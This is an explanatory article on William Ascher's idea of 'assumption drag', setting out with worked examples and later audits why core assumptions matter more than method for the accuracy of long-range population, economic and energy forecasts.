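# Assumption drag: why core assumptions matter more than method for forecast accuracy

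## What a forecast is made of and how its error is measured

Assumption drag is the continued use of a core assumption in a forecast after the data have contradicted it. The political scientist William Ascher coined the term in *Forecasting* (1978) after comparing fifty years of American forecasts with actual outcomes. He concluded that accuracy depended mainly on forecasters' core assumptions, many of them out of date, and very little on how sophisticated their methods were.

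### Assumption, data and method

A forecaster combines data, core assumptions and a method. The data are the record of how the quantity has behaved so far. A core assumption is a belief about the context of the forecast, such as a growth rate or a fertility level, that the forecaster chooses before applying the method and that largely determines the result. The method is the procedure that turns the assumptions and data into a forecast. It can be as simple as extending a line on a graph with a ruler, or it can be an econometric model (equations whose coefficients the forecaster estimates from past data), a computer simulation or a panel of experts.

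A forecast's assumptions can determine almost all of its results. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), a review of long-range American energy forecasts, describes a study by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria that took several years and cost millions of dollars. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar there, reproduced its results almost exactly with a hand calculator and some of the study's key input assumptions.

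Suppose a country's electricity use stands at 100, and two people forecast it with a horizon of fifteen years, the horizon being the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. Forecaster A sees that use has been growing at 7% a year and extends the trend to get 100 × 1.07^15 ≈ 276. Forecaster B distrusts simply extending the trend and builds an economic model. B expects national income to grow at 4% a year and estimates from past data that each 1% of income growth brings 1.75% more electricity use, a ratio economists call an elasticity. Since 4 × 1.75 = 7, B also forecasts growth of 7% a year and arrives at 276.

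Growth then turns out to be 2.5% a year, and use reaches 145. Both forecasts are about 90% too high. B did more work than A and could give better reasons, but both assumed that electricity use would keep growing as it had. Someone comparing their errors would see no reason to prefer either method, and averaging the two forecasts would still give 276.

The numbers are close to actual US figures. According to the National Academies' *Historical Perspective*, a chapter on electricity and economic growth, US electricity use grew by 6.7% a year from 1960 to 1973 and by 2.0% a year from 1973 to 1983.

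B's elasticity is hard to classify as method or assumption. B estimated it from data, which makes it look like part of the method, but also assumed it would hold for another fifteen years, which past data can't settle. *Forecasting accuracy and the assumption of constancy*, an article on statistical forecasting, makes the more general point that statisticians rely on a stable structure in the data and tend to forget that they have done so. It makes sense to count the equation and its estimated coefficient as method, and the belief that the coefficient will stay the same as a core assumption.

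The choice of equation can introduce an assumption that nobody intended. The National Academies' chapter fits a straight line to data from 1947 to 1983, with each extra dollar of gross national product (GNP, in 1972 prices) adding about 2.12 kilowatt-hours of electricity use. Average use per dollar was only 0.6 to 0.8 kilowatt-hours early in that period and 1.57 at the end. Dividing 2.12 by those averages gives the elasticity, which falls from around 3 to around 1.35. A forecaster who had fitted a constant elasticity in the 1950s would therefore have overshot badly even if the straight line had held perfectly.

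### Percentage error and horizon

Percentage error is the gap between forecast and outcome as a percentage of the outcome. For A and B that is (276 − 145) / 145, or about 90%. The figure depends heavily on the horizon, because a wrong growth rate compounds. With 7% growth forecast and 2.5% realised, the error after h years is (1.07 / 1.025)^h − 1, which comes to 24% after five years, 54% after ten and 90% after fifteen, even though the growth rate is wrong by the same 4.5 percentage points every year. An audit (a study that collects old forecasts and compares them with what happened) can therefore mislead if it compares one method's five-year forecasts with another's fifteen-year forecasts, because the shorter horizon will make the first method look more accurate.

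The measure also treats high and low misses differently. A forecast of 276 against an outcome of 145 is 90% too high, while a forecast of 145 against an outcome of 276 is only 47% too low. It also makes forecasts of things that change slowly look more accurate than they are. A expected use to rise by 176 and it rose by 45, so A overstated the increase almost fourfold, although the error in the total was only 90%. The gap between the error in the total and the error in the change is larger still in population forecasting, because most of the people in a ten-year forecast are already alive when it is made.

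Averaging errors without their plus and minus signs also hides whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Ten forecasts that were all 30% too high have the same average error as five that were 30% too high and five that were 30% too low, but only the one-sided pattern suggests that the forecasters shared a mistaken belief.

### Forecasts and projections

B could argue that the forecast said only that use would reach 276 if income grew at 4% and the elasticity stayed at 1.75. That is a conditional projection, and the outcome of 145 does not refute it, because the conditions were not met. *Major Global Modeling Studies*, a chapter of a 1982 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, makes the same distinction. An unconditional forecast concerns what will in all probability happen, while a conditional one concerns what is more or less likely given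 stated assumptions about conditions and policies.

Official agencies mostly publish conditional forecasts. The assumptions in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook chapter *Employment Projections* include no major war and no marked change in the average working week. The Bureau asks readers to treat the results as likely outcomes given those assumptions.

In *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?* (1982), the demographer Nathan Keyfitz criticised demographers in official agencies for protecting themselves with the word "projection", which leaves the user responsible for treating the numbers as forecasts. Users do treat them as forecasts, he argued, and the conditions are often vague or missing. Anyone who tries to work through the arithmetic from the published assumptions "will find the way blocked at the start". He also saw little value in the usual high, medium and low variants. Unless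 the agency gives the chance that the outcome will fall between high and low, whether 50% or 99.9%, the outer variants add little to the middle one, which is the one people use. *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), a workshop paper from the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making, described much the same behaviour among users of energy projections, who promptly drop the cautionary language.

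Keyfitz therefore judged projections as forecasts, which seems right for questions of accuracy, at least where the agency marks one variant as the likely one. There is also a logical reason to do so. If a projection is read strictly as a conditional statement and its arithmetic is correct, it can miss only because its assumptions were false. All of its error would then come from assumptions by definition, and Ascher's conclusion would be true without any historical evidence.

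### The 1970s

Ascher was writing when confidence in large models was high. Armstrong (1978), in *Forecasting with Econometric Methods*, surveyed 21 experts in econometrics and found that 95% believed econometric methods gave more accurate short-term forecasts than other methods. About 72% believed that more complex econometric methods did better than simpler ones. Computers had also made it possible to simulate the world economy. OTA's *Global Models, World Futures, and Public Policy* (1982) compares five such models and reports that federal agencies' use of models was significant and growing.

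The best known of the five was World 3, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the Club of Rome, an international group of businessmen, academics and civil servants. The team published its results in 1972 as *The Limits to Growth*. World 3 linked population, resources, capital, agriculture and pollution. The team based it on history from 1900 to 1970 and ran it forward to 2100. They assumed that technology could not replace natural resources. In their runs, unchecked growth ended in collapse even when they doubled the stock of non-renewable resources. A few years earlier, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute had extrapolated postwar trends in *The Year 2000* and forecast fairly smooth economic growth for thirty years and beyond. OTA's analysts concluded that the computer models' results are only as reliable as the assumptions, structural decisions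 and data that go into them.

A long run of steady trends ended in 1973, when the Arab oil-exporting countries imposed an embargo and the price of oil jumped. For decades American energy use had risen in step with national output, and forecasters had projected the two together. Craig and colleagues report that the last official US forecast before the embargo had energy use growing 3.6% a year and reaching 201 exajoules in 2000 (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). Actual use in 2000 was 103 exajoules. *Growth in the demand for electrical energy in the United States* reports that electricity sales, which had been growing about 7% a year, stopped growing in 1974, and attributes this to large price increases and conservation after the embargo.

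Economists use the term structural break for a lasting change of this kind in the level or trend of a series, or in the relation between two series. Breaks are much easier to see afterwards. The National Academies' chapter, which uses data up to 1984, shows that the ratio of electricity growth to GNP growth fell from about 2 before 1973 to about 1, but it leaves open whether the postwar relation had broken or the low points in the latest data were part of an ordinary cycle around it.

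### Three claims in one

Ascher concludes that assumptions cause most of the error in forecasts, that those assumptions were outdated and not merely wrong, and that method makes little difference. A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, in *Social Security and the Politics of Assumptions*, Light (1985) traced inaccurate forecasts for the American pension system to four separate causes: assumption drag, technique, politics, and the social and economic environment.

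To test whether assumptions cause most of the error, an investigator can replace the assumed values with the true ones and see how much of the error disappears. The claim gains support if most of it does and loses support if the forecasts remain far off. This test is uninformative for Forecaster A, whose assumed growth rate is the forecast, so blaming the rate just repeats that the forecast was wrong. It is informative for B, whose assumed income growth is an input to a model. Suppose income actually grew at 2.5% a year. Rerunning B's model with that figure gives 190 instead of 276 and reduces the error from 90% to 31%. The remaining error comes from the elasticity, which had fallen to 1. An analyst who counts only inputs as assumptions would attribute that remainder to the model, though it also reflects a belief that was no longer true.

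The choice of statistic can also change how much the assumptions seem to matter. Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019) collected forecasts of German gross domestic product together with the assumptions behind them, and found that over 75% of the squared forecast errors moved together with squared errors in the assumptions. Yet they estimated that perfect assumptions would have reduced the typical (root mean squared) error only from 1.52% to 1.13%, or by about a quarter.

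To judge whether an assumption was outdated, we need to know what the forecaster could have known at the time. If growth in electricity use had already been near 2.5% for five years when A made the forecast, and A still used the old 7%, that is assumption drag. If growth had stayed at 7% until the forecast and slowed only afterwards, A was wrong but had not ignored anything. Drag is more likely when forecasts made well after a trend has changed all err in the same direction and move towards the new trend only gradually with each edition. It is less likely when the trend changed after the forecast, or when forecasters promptly revised their assumptions once it had changed. The official forecast of 201 exajoules was not an instance of drag by this standard, since 3.6% was close to the growth of the preceding two decades.

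Forecasts by American utilities are a more promising example of assumption drag. Each year the North American Electric Reliability Council surveyed utilities about expected demand growth over the next ten years. The forecasts, reproduced by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), fell from 5.7% a year in 1977 to 4.7% in 1979, 3.4% in 1981, 2.8% in 1983 and 2.2% in 1985. This looks very much like drag, given that actual growth averaged 2.0% from 1973 to 1983. But a planner in 1977 had only a few unusual years to go on, one of them a recession, and the National Academies' caution in the mid-1980s suggests that a reasonable person could have expected a rebound. The evidence of drag is therefore stronger for the forecasts of the early 1980s than for the 1977 forecast.

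Testing the claim that method makes little difference requires forecasters to use different methods on the same data over the same horizon. The claim holds if elaborate methods do no better than simple ones, and fails if one kind of method is regularly more accurate. Comparing A and B doesn't test it, because they used the same growth rate in both methods. A hypothetical Forecaster C has A's data but follows a fixed rule that trends fade, cutting the growth rate by a tenth each year, from 7% to 6.3% and so on. C forecasts 172, which is 19% too high, while the others are 90% too high. C's rule reduced the error by changing the assumption, so assumptions can cause most of the error while the choice of method still matters a good deal. One success is weak evidence for the rule, since C would have been 38% too low if growth had stayed at 7%. The rule would have to be more accurate across many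 different series, including some in which the old trend continued.

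## Ascher's 1978 comparison of fifty years of forecasts

In the 1970s governments and companies committed billions of dollars based on long-range forecasts, with no good way to judge which ones to trust. To help them, Ascher collected experts' forecasts of American trends in population, the economy, energy, transport and technology, made over about fifty years, and compared them with the outcomes. Before the outcome is known, a planner can often find out when the forecasters did their work, what method they used and what they assumed. Ascher wanted to know which of these were associated with accuracy.

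Armstrong, Brodie and McIntyre (1987), in *Forecasting Methods for Marketing*, summarise Ascher's results as suggesting that large errors were common and that forecasters had achieved little improvement in practice over the previous few decades. Among forecasts for the same target year, newer ones were more accurate than older ones, but more sophisticated methods brought no comparable gain in accuracy.

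The lack of improvement is an argument against relying heavily on method. Over those decades forecasters added econometric models and computer simulations to their simpler tools, and if technique had been the main obstacle, their errors should have shrunk. But the world may have become harder to forecast over the same period. The break of 1973 came just as large models were coming into wide use.

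### Comparing five fields

Population, energy and transport forecasts use different units, so comparing their accuracy requires a common scale, usually percentage error. But the percentage error in a forecast of total population can be small even when an assumption behind it is badly wrong. Suppose a population has no migration and 10 deaths per thousand people each year, and demographers expect 17 births per thousand when there will be 25. Their forecast of the total will be only 4% too low after five years and 15% too low after twenty. Their forecast of births will be 32% too low from the first year, and a school system that relies on it will be short of about a third of the places it needs when those children reach school age. A small average error in total population is therefore poor evidence that demographers choose better assumptions than energy analysts do.

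Fertility is the core assumption that matters most in long-range population forecasts. According to *Don't Panic*, an article on population projection, experts in the 1930s assumed that the low American fertility of the time would continue, and so projected slow growth and rapid ageing. The baby boom followed. Assuming low fertility was consistent with the data in 1935, but it was assumption drag if a demographer still did so in 1950, several years into the boom.

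Errors in fertility assumptions also spread to other fields. A long-range forecast of national output often multiplies the number of workers by the hours they work and their output per hour. For the first fifteen or twenty years, nearly all the future workers are already alive, but after that their number depends on the fertility assumption. Energy forecasters use national output as an input, and transport forecasters need both population and income. Ascher's five fields are therefore not independent tests of his conclusion, because one wrong belief about family size or economic growth can produce errors in several of them.

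Some published forecasts also had a purpose besides accuracy. Craig and colleagues describe one that the US Atomic Energy Commission prepared in 1962 to make the case for nuclear power plants, using past growth in electricity use and optimistic estimates of nuclear power's cost. Someone comparing methods would probably classify the demand forecast as trend extrapolation and count its error against that method, though the Commission had a reason to prefer a high growth rate whatever method it used.

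The timing of the book limits what it could show about complex methods. It came out in April 1978, and Ascher could score only forecasts whose target years had already passed. Any twenty-year forecast had to date from before 1958, and any thirty-year forecast from before 1948. Large computer models became common only in the 1960s, so he could score most of their forecasts only at horizons of about fifteen years or less. World 3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, could be checked against barely five years of outcomes. The many forecasts of American energy use in 2000 could not be scored for more than twenty years.

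### The argument about core assumptions

Ascher argues that forecasters form their core assumptions largely independently of their method. They may assume, for example, that families will stay small or that energy use will keep pace with output, and then use the method to work out what that implies. In his view, the choice of method is either secondary or obvious when the assumptions are right, and no method can make up for wrong ones.

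Keepin (1984), in *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios*, examined the large Austrian-based study of world energy that he had been able to reproduce on a hand calculator. He treated its computer models as a black box, comparing only their inputs and outputs. Several of the principal results were in effect already present in the input data, which the study's analysts had set informally and which passed through the models unchanged. His sensitivity analysis, which varied the inputs to see how far the results moved, was also evidence against the study's claim to be robust. The case shows that a project with a very large budget could end up reporting its own assumptions, though one study can't show how common this was.

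World 3 is harder to fit into Ascher's account. Its builders tried more optimistic inputs, including unlimited nuclear power with extensive recycling, strict pollution control, doubled farm yields and perfectly effective voluntary birth control. *Major Global Modeling Studies* reports that none of these technological changes, alone or combined, delayed collapse beyond 2100. Sometimes a shortage of resources caused the collapse, and sometimes pollution or hunger did. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, points to two features of the early Club of Rome models that help explain this. They did not include technological progress as an input, and they assumed that nobody would respond to worsening pollution or depletion.

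Those are core assumptions by any reasonable definition, but the modellers had built them into the equations, so changing the inputs could not expose them. A forecaster who chooses such a model also chooses its assumptions, and it makes little sense to ask which of the two caused the error.

Ascher's phrase about method being "secondary or obvious" also covers two different situations. Method is unimportant only when several reasonable methods would give about the same answer. When the assumption rules out all but one method, the right choice is easy but can still make a large difference to the result. Suppose Forecaster A had been right about 7% growth, so that electricity use did rise from 100 to 276. A belief in constant percentage growth requires compounding, and adding a fixed 7 units a year instead would have given 205, which is 26% too low.

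Better technique probably can't fully make up for a wrong assumption. Craig and colleagues use conditions from the analysts Hodges and Dewar for when a model can make predictions that deserve high confidence. The situation must be observable, and analysts must be able to collect ample and accurate data on it. Its structure must also stay constant over time and when conditions outside the model vary. Satellite orbits meet these conditions. The structure of long-range energy use isn't constant enough because people invent new technologies and change their habits, and more equations or better estimates of past relationships can't change that.

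A forecaster can still choose a method that relies less on constancy, such as Forecaster C's rule that growth fades. Giving a wide range instead of a single number can stop a planner from building for only one outcome, though it won't make the central forecast more accurate. "Cannot save the forecast" is fair if saving means turning a badly wrong forecast into a good one, but not all methods fail equally badly.

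### Why newer forecasts were more accurate

The finding about recency is important to Ascher's case because it links accuracy to the age of the assumptions. Someone forecasting 1975 in 1970 knows about ten more years of events than someone forecasting it in 1960. If the newer forecast tends to be more accurate whatever method produced it, fresh assumptions seem to matter more than method.

However, a newer forecast for the same year also has a shorter horizon, so an error in its growth rate has less time to compound. The American utilities' yearly forecasts of electricity demand show how much this can matter. Suppose, for simplicity, that demand grew at a steady 2.5% a year until 1987 and that each edition's rate applied to every year up to then. The last column of the table gives the utilities' error if they had started each forecast from the correct current demand but never revised the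 5.7% annual growth they expected in 1977.

| Forecast made in | Years ahead | Growth expected | Error for 1987 | Error for 1987 with growth kept at 5.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 10 | 5.7% | +36% | +36% |
| 1979 | 8 | 4.7% | +19% | +28% |
| 1981 | 6 | 3.4% | +5% | +20% |
| 1983 | 4 | 2.8% | +1% | +13% |
| 1985 | 2 | 2.2% | −1% | +6% |

Utilities would have cut their error from 36% to 6% just by waiting, even if they had learned nothing about growth. The error fell by about 31 percentage points between the 1977 and 1981 editions. Roughly 16 of those points came from the shorter horizon and the more recent starting level, and 15 from the lower growth rate.

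Collecting more forecasts for the same target year doesn't separate the effect of newer assumptions from that of a shorter horizon, because a forecast made a year later also has a horizon one year shorter. An investigator could compare assumed growth rates instead of levels, since an error in an annual rate doesn't compound. By that measure the utilities did learn, because their expected rate moved towards the actual one. A cleaner test would compare forecasts made in the same year for the same target year, some with current inputs and others with inputs several years old. With the horizon held constant, a consistent advantage for the current inputs would be good evidence for Ascher's explanation.

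The finding is useful to planners choosing between two forecasts. Other things being equal, the newer one is likely to be more accurate, whether the advantage comes from better assumptions or a closer target date. The finding is much weaker as evidence about why forecasts fail.

This also affects what a forecasting office should spend its money on. An office that redoes a simple forecast every year will have one that is six months old on average. If it can afford to rebuild a large model only every four years, that model's forecast will be two years old on average, plus the time it took to build. The large model has to be accurate enough to make up for at least eighteen months of extra age. It may well be, but any comparison between the two should account for the difference in age.

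### How assumptions go out of date

The term "assumption drag" is used well beyond Ascher's book. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, cite pages 52 and 202–203 of the book for the term and use it to explain errors in Danish road forecasts. One reason Ascher gives for assumption drag is that forecasters are specialists who borrow inputs from other fields, where specialists may already have abandoned them.

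Suppose a demographic office publishes a population projection in 1970, using birth data up to 1968. An economist uses it in 1972 to forecast national output, and an electricity planner uses the economist's figures in 1974. The planner's report is dated 1974, but part of it relies on birth data that ends in 1968. If fertility has fallen sharply since then, demographers will know but the planner probably won't, even though everyone involved may have been careful within their own subject.

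Because forecasters sometimes borrow old assumptions, a forecast's publication date is a poor guide to how current its assumptions are. The age of the oldest input that substantially affects the result would be a better guide, but readers can work it out only if the forecasters disclose where their inputs came from. If some recent forecasts contain old assumptions, comparing forecasts by publication date will understate how much fresh assumptions help, although this is offset to some degree because recent forecasts also benefit from a shorter horizon.

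Drag can begin with a reasonable decision to wait. When a birth rate or growth rate turns, forecasters can't tell at first whether the change is lasting or random. If they treat a lasting change as random, their errors will be large until they accept the new trend. But they can also accept a trend too soon. The Danish forecasters took the fall in traffic after the oil crises of the 1970s for a lasting trend, and traffic then boomed again in the 1980s. Their first mistake was trusting new data too readily, which is close to the opposite of drag. It became drag when they kept the assumption after traffic had recovered.

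People who use forecasts can add to the pressure to keep an old assumption. In reviewing what makes forecasts influential, Ascher notes that policymakers often find expert advice more useful when it agrees with what they already believe. A forecaster who abandons the prevailing view early may therefore be right but have little influence. Ascher also observes that forecasters have reason to understate their uncertainty, because they fear losing credibility. Together these points suggest that newer data alone may not eliminate assumption drag, though neither shows that a particular forecaster kept an assumption for these reasons.

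### How well the comparison tests method

Ascher compared forecasts that people had published in the ordinary course of their work. Nobody had assigned the methods at random, so a method's record depends partly on when forecasters used it and what they used it for.

Growth in American electricity use slowed in 1973 from an average of 6.7% a year to 2.0%, which shows how misleading such a record can be. If those averages are taken as steady rates, a forecaster who extended the 6.7% trend in 1960 to forecast 1970 would have been exactly right, while a computer model built in 1970 that gave the same 6.7% for the years to 1980 would have been 37% too high. The difference in accuracy comes entirely from the decade being forecast. In his later paper, Ascher similarly warns that some methods work particularly well in one period and poorly in another. He adds that developers keep altering their methods,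 so the success of an early version may be a poor guide to the accuracy of the current one.

The bias could also favor complex methods, because an agency that can pay for a large model can probably also pay for better data and more experienced staff. If that was usually the case, the failure of complex methods to outperform simpler ones is stronger evidence against them than it first appears. Only comparisons matched for date, horizon and subject can show which bias was larger.

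Forecasters also copied one another and relied on the same official figures, so their forecasts provided less evidence than their number suggests. If *n* forecasts have equally variable errors and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 20 / 16.2, or about 1.2, independent forecasts. Twenty energy forecasts that were all too high in 1975 might therefore reflect little more than one mistake about growth.

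When an extrapolator and a modeller copy their growth rate from the same agency, their errors will be similar almost regardless of how each then makes the forecast. This supports Ascher's description of forecasters choosing assumptions separately from methods, but it is much weaker evidence of how the methods would perform if each forecaster used them to estimate the growth rate independently.

Small samples also make it easy to miss a real difference between methods. Suppose there are six forecasts from complex models and six from simple methods, all independent and with the same horizon, and the errors in each group have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 20 × √(1/6 + 1/6), or about 11.5 points. Even if complex models were truly 10 points more accurate on average, a sample of this size would often fail to show it.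 Dividing a collection of forecasts by field, method, horizon and target year soon produces groups this small.

There is also direct evidence that method can matter over long horizons. Armstrong and colleagues report that econometric methods were more accurate in all seven comparisons with extrapolation and all three with subjective forecasts. A separate review by the forecasting researcher Robert Fildes found 20 studies of long-range forecasting. Econometric methods were more accurate than the alternatives in 15, less accurate in 2 and tied in 3. Armstrong and colleagues' explanation is that over a few months random variation swamps the effect of changes in income or prices, while over many years those changes become large enough for a causal model to pick up.

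These counts of wins don't measure how much accuracy improved. They still make it hard to accept that method generally makes little difference, especially since Ascher could observe few large models over long horizons. But Armstrong and colleagues agree with him that complexity adds little. They argue that forecasters need to identify the important variables and the direction of their effects, and that crude estimates of the size of those effects are usually good enough. If so, a simple causal model would have most of the advantage of an elaborate one.

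Ascher's evidence supports the narrower claim that forecasters who used more sophisticated methods, with the assumptions they chose, did not produce visibly better forecasts. This is still useful to policymakers, since published forecasts come with their assumptions already chosen. His observation that forecasters using different methods often make the same assumptions also holds up well, so a planner gains little from consulting several models without asking where their inputs came from. His more general claim that assumptions cause most of the error is plausible, but comparing published forecasts can't measure their share of it. That would require running the same models again with different inputs.

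### Ascher's later view

Shubik (1979) reviewed the book for the *Journal of Economic Literature*. A second printing came out that year, which may be why some later writers cite the book as Ascher (1979).

By 1981 Ascher had turned to complex models. He judged their accuracy in forecasting economic and energy trends undistinguished and expected it to remain so, but thought users were neglecting their other strengths. They can represent how one part of a system affects another, and they preserve counter-intuitive results that a person forecasting by judgement might dismiss. He recommended using models with more varied structures, including models of small-scale processes alongside those of the whole economy. He also wanted some models run mechanically and others adjusted by judgement, and he wanted modellers to represent how policymakers would react to events.

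A method can therefore do more than turn assumptions into forecasts. A model's results follow from what its builders put in, but the builders may not have foreseen what their assumptions implied. The model can help them find an assumption they want to drop, even if its forecasts are no more accurate than those from a simple trend.

Ascher returned to the difficulty of modelling policymakers' reactions in his 2005 paper, a survey of research priorities in environmental forecasting for the National Research Council. Economists often deal with this problem by assuming that society will respond in the best available way, for example by moving to whichever mix of energy sources minimises cost after allowing for risk. Ascher objects that real systems may not adjust automatically or at once, and that policymakers have institutional and personal interests. An optimisation model therefore rests on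 a strong assumption about politics, which its users could easily mistake for a technical convenience.

The same paper blurs the old division between assumptions and method. Ascher lists the methodological approach, such as an econometric model or an extrapolation, separately from the theoretical content that drives its projections. His example of such content is the relationship between industrial expansion and pollution. Two econometric models can use the same technique but make different assumptions about that relationship. A comparison of econometric models with other methods would group them together and miss this important difference.

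He also advises forecasters to consider a wide range of influences first, so that they don't overlook something like technological progress, and then to choose which to model based on their budget and how well they understand the system. Highly complex models that include poorly understood factors risk adding error, and they make it harder to assess how uncertain the result is. This goes further than saying that method makes little difference, because it implies that method can make forecasts worse.

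Choosing a reliable model in advance remains hard because environmental forecasts often look decades ahead. Ascher considers four substitutes for waiting and finds a weakness in each:

- **Testing a long-range model on short-term forecasts** can't reveal changes in the underlying relationships that come later.
- **Looking at the past record of a method** runs into the changes in periods and in the methods themselves that also limit his 1978 comparison.
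- **Checking whether a model reproduces history** is a weak test, because modellers typically choose its parameters to fit past patterns.
- **Comparing several leading models** gives an indication of uncertainty when they disagree, but agreement may only mean that their builders share an outlook and the same data.

Users have good reason to doubt a model that fails one of these checks, but passing them all doesn't establish that it is reliable. Ascher still thought it worth studying whether a combination of the checks could screen out poor models.

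Conditional forecasts raise a problem for any audit, including Ascher's own. He gives the example of a global warming forecast that assumes governments will fail to carry out the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. If they carry it out more fully than assumed, the gap between forecast and outcome isn't an error in the ordinary sense. He refers readers to his 1989 article *Beyond accuracy* for what this means for judging accuracy.

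To counter shared assumptions, Ascher proposed bringing several models or groups of experts together and publishing their different forecasts without pressing for a consensus. The aim was to find out which assumptions are open to dispute and what difference they make, so that decision makers can hedge. He thought forecasters had made remarkable progress over the previous thirty years in moving beyond projecting only the most likely trend. He was less sure that decision makers would take in the alternatives they were given.

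Ascher thought that improving the models was sometimes a better investment than improving their inputs. To forecast certain fish populations more accurately, a government might have to pay for expensive monitoring of ocean temperatures and existing stocks. If scientists have a weak understanding of how the stocks behave, Ascher suggests, improving the models may be more cost-effective.

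## Later audits of energy forecasts

In 2002, Craig and colleagues scored forecasts of American energy use in 2000, which Ascher had been unable to do. They started from a 1979 Department of Energy review that had collected dozens of these forecasts. Americans used about 105 exajoules in 2000 (the audit also gives 103), at the very bottom of the forecast range. Almost every forecaster of the 1970s would have thought a figure that low implausible.

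### Forecasts for the year 2000

Chauncey Starr, like most of these forecasters, relied on the postwar link between energy use and national output, and assumed that output would keep growing at its postwar rate. Both assumptions failed after 1973. Starr also projected that the share of energy used to generate electricity, which had been rising by 2.6% a year, would reach 50% in 2000. The actual share was 33%. His projected share would have passed 100% in 2027, so the trend had to end before then, but his method gave no way to estimate when.

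Starr was writing before the break, so these assumptions were wrong rather than outdated. Forecasts made after 1973 are a better test of assumption drag. The official forecast of 201 exajoules was cut to 172 in 1975, which removed only about 30% of the eventual error. Two years of unusual data perhaps did not justify a larger cut. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson still expected 168 exajoules, over 60% too many. The case for assumption drag is stronger here, because the old relation had by then been breaking down for six years.

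Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast assumed oil at roughly $25 a barrel and electricity at about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, close to the average prices in 2000. Craig and colleagues cite work by Sanstad and others showing that forecasts of this type match actual consumption only if the analyst enters energy prices several times higher than the real ones. Sanstad's group blamed the models' inability to represent technological change as something that happens within the economy. The faulty assumption was in the equations, much like Forecaster B's elasticity, so better price forecasts would not have removed it.

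A forecast can also be accurate because its errors cancel. In 1963 the research group Resources for the Future projected steady growth in energy use, and its figure for 1980 was about right. Growth had been faster than projected in the 1960s and much slower after the 1973 oil embargo. By 2000 the errors no longer cancelled, and the group's middle projection of 141 exajoules was more than a third too high.

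The physicist Amory Lovins came closest to actual energy use in 2000, with a "soft path" scenario meant to show that a low-energy future was feasible, but much of the detail behind it was wrong. The scenario had energy use falling at the end of the century, when it was rising by 1.7% a year, and no nuclear power left by 2000. Expert opinion would not have helped a planner choose this scenario. When Greenberger and colleagues asked nearly 200 energy specialists to grade studies of the period for analytical quality, those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins an E, the lowest grade, while those who favoured conservation gave him an A−.

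### Complexity and accuracy

Craig and colleagues found no evidence that more complex models forecast more accurately than simpler ones. They rely partly on a study by Huss of forecasts that American utilities made between 1972 and 1982, in which econometric techniques failed to beat trend extrapolation and judgement in any sector. They suggest this is because large models take so much work to keep current that analysts have too little time left for the data and the scenarios, and because outsiders find it hard to check the assumptions.

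This agrees with Ascher, but the audit is a set of instructive cases. Like his comparison, it does not match methods by when the forecasts were made and how far ahead they extended.

One of the cases is evidence that method matters. In the 1970s the California Energy Commission used end-use analysis, which builds up demand from the equipment people own and how they use it. Air conditioning had reached the Sacramento valley in the 1960s, and by the late 1970s nearly every household there had it. The commission reasoned that further growth from new buyers was therefore unlikely, and this was central to its correct conclusion that electricity growth would slow. Residential air conditioning used about as much electricity in 1999 as in 1975.

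An analyst extending the trend in total sales would have had no reason to ask how many homes still lacked an air conditioner. The commission's method led its staff to a better assumption, so both deserve some credit. The staff could still have been wrong, for instance if people had built much larger houses or kept them colder.

### How a good total can hide bad assumptions

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US Department of Energy's statistical agency, has published its *Annual Energy Outlook* since the early 1980s. Every edition forecasts the same quantities, giving researchers a long run of comparable forecasts that Ascher did not have.

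The early forecasts look very accurate for energy use but much less so for prices. Holte and Reiser checked the 1982 to 1998 editions for the agency itself in *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation*. The average absolute error was 1.7% for both total energy use and electricity sales, but 35% to 72% for oil, coal and natural gas prices.

*An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts*, by Winebrake and Sakva, examined errors by sector as well as in total. In five-year forecasts made between 1982 and 1998, the mean error for total energy use was 0.1%, with overestimates and underestimates offsetting each other. But the forecasts were on average 5.9% too high for industrial use and 4.5% too low for transport.

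Suppose a country uses 100 units of energy: 36 in industry, 27 in transport and 37 in homes, shops and offices. Forecasters who make the same errors as EIA will expect about 38.1 units in industry and 25.8 in transport. If they also expect 36.2 in buildings, their total is 100.1.

| Sector | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 38.1 | 36 | +5.9% |
| Transport | 25.8 | 27 | −4.5% |
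| Buildings | 36.2 | 37 | −2.2% |
| Total | 100.1 | 100 | +0.1% |

Anyone planning refineries or gas pipelines needs the sector forecasts, which are much less accurate than the total. Checking the total may not reveal these errors, even years later. If the same errors in growth persist for twenty years and the sectors keep their shares, the forecast will be about 26% too high for industry and 17% too low for transport, but the total will still be within 2%.

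An accurate total can even discourage improvement. If the forecasters corrected their underestimate of transport, their error for the total would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%, and an auditor who looked only at the total would conclude that the forecast had become worse.

Holte and Reiser describe a forecast in which large errors offset one another. In the 1982 edition of its forecasts, EIA predicted that Americans would use 16.99 million barrels of oil a day in 1990, which was exactly right. But its forecast for transport was 2.5 million barrels a day too low, while its forecasts were too high by about 1.0 million for industry, 0.6 million for buildings and 1.2 million for power stations (the published figures do not quite cancel). Its analysts had assumed that oil would stay expensive, so they expected more efficient cars and less driving than there turned out to be. They also underestimated how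 much natural gas would replace oil in buildings and power stations.

Winebrake and Sakva found no evidence that the forecasts for any sector improved over two decades. During that time EIA replaced its main model with the much more detailed National Energy Modeling System, first used for the 1994 edition. Their result fits Ascher's finding that better technique brought little visible gain, though few of the new model's five-year forecasts were old enough to check.

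### The overestimates after 2000

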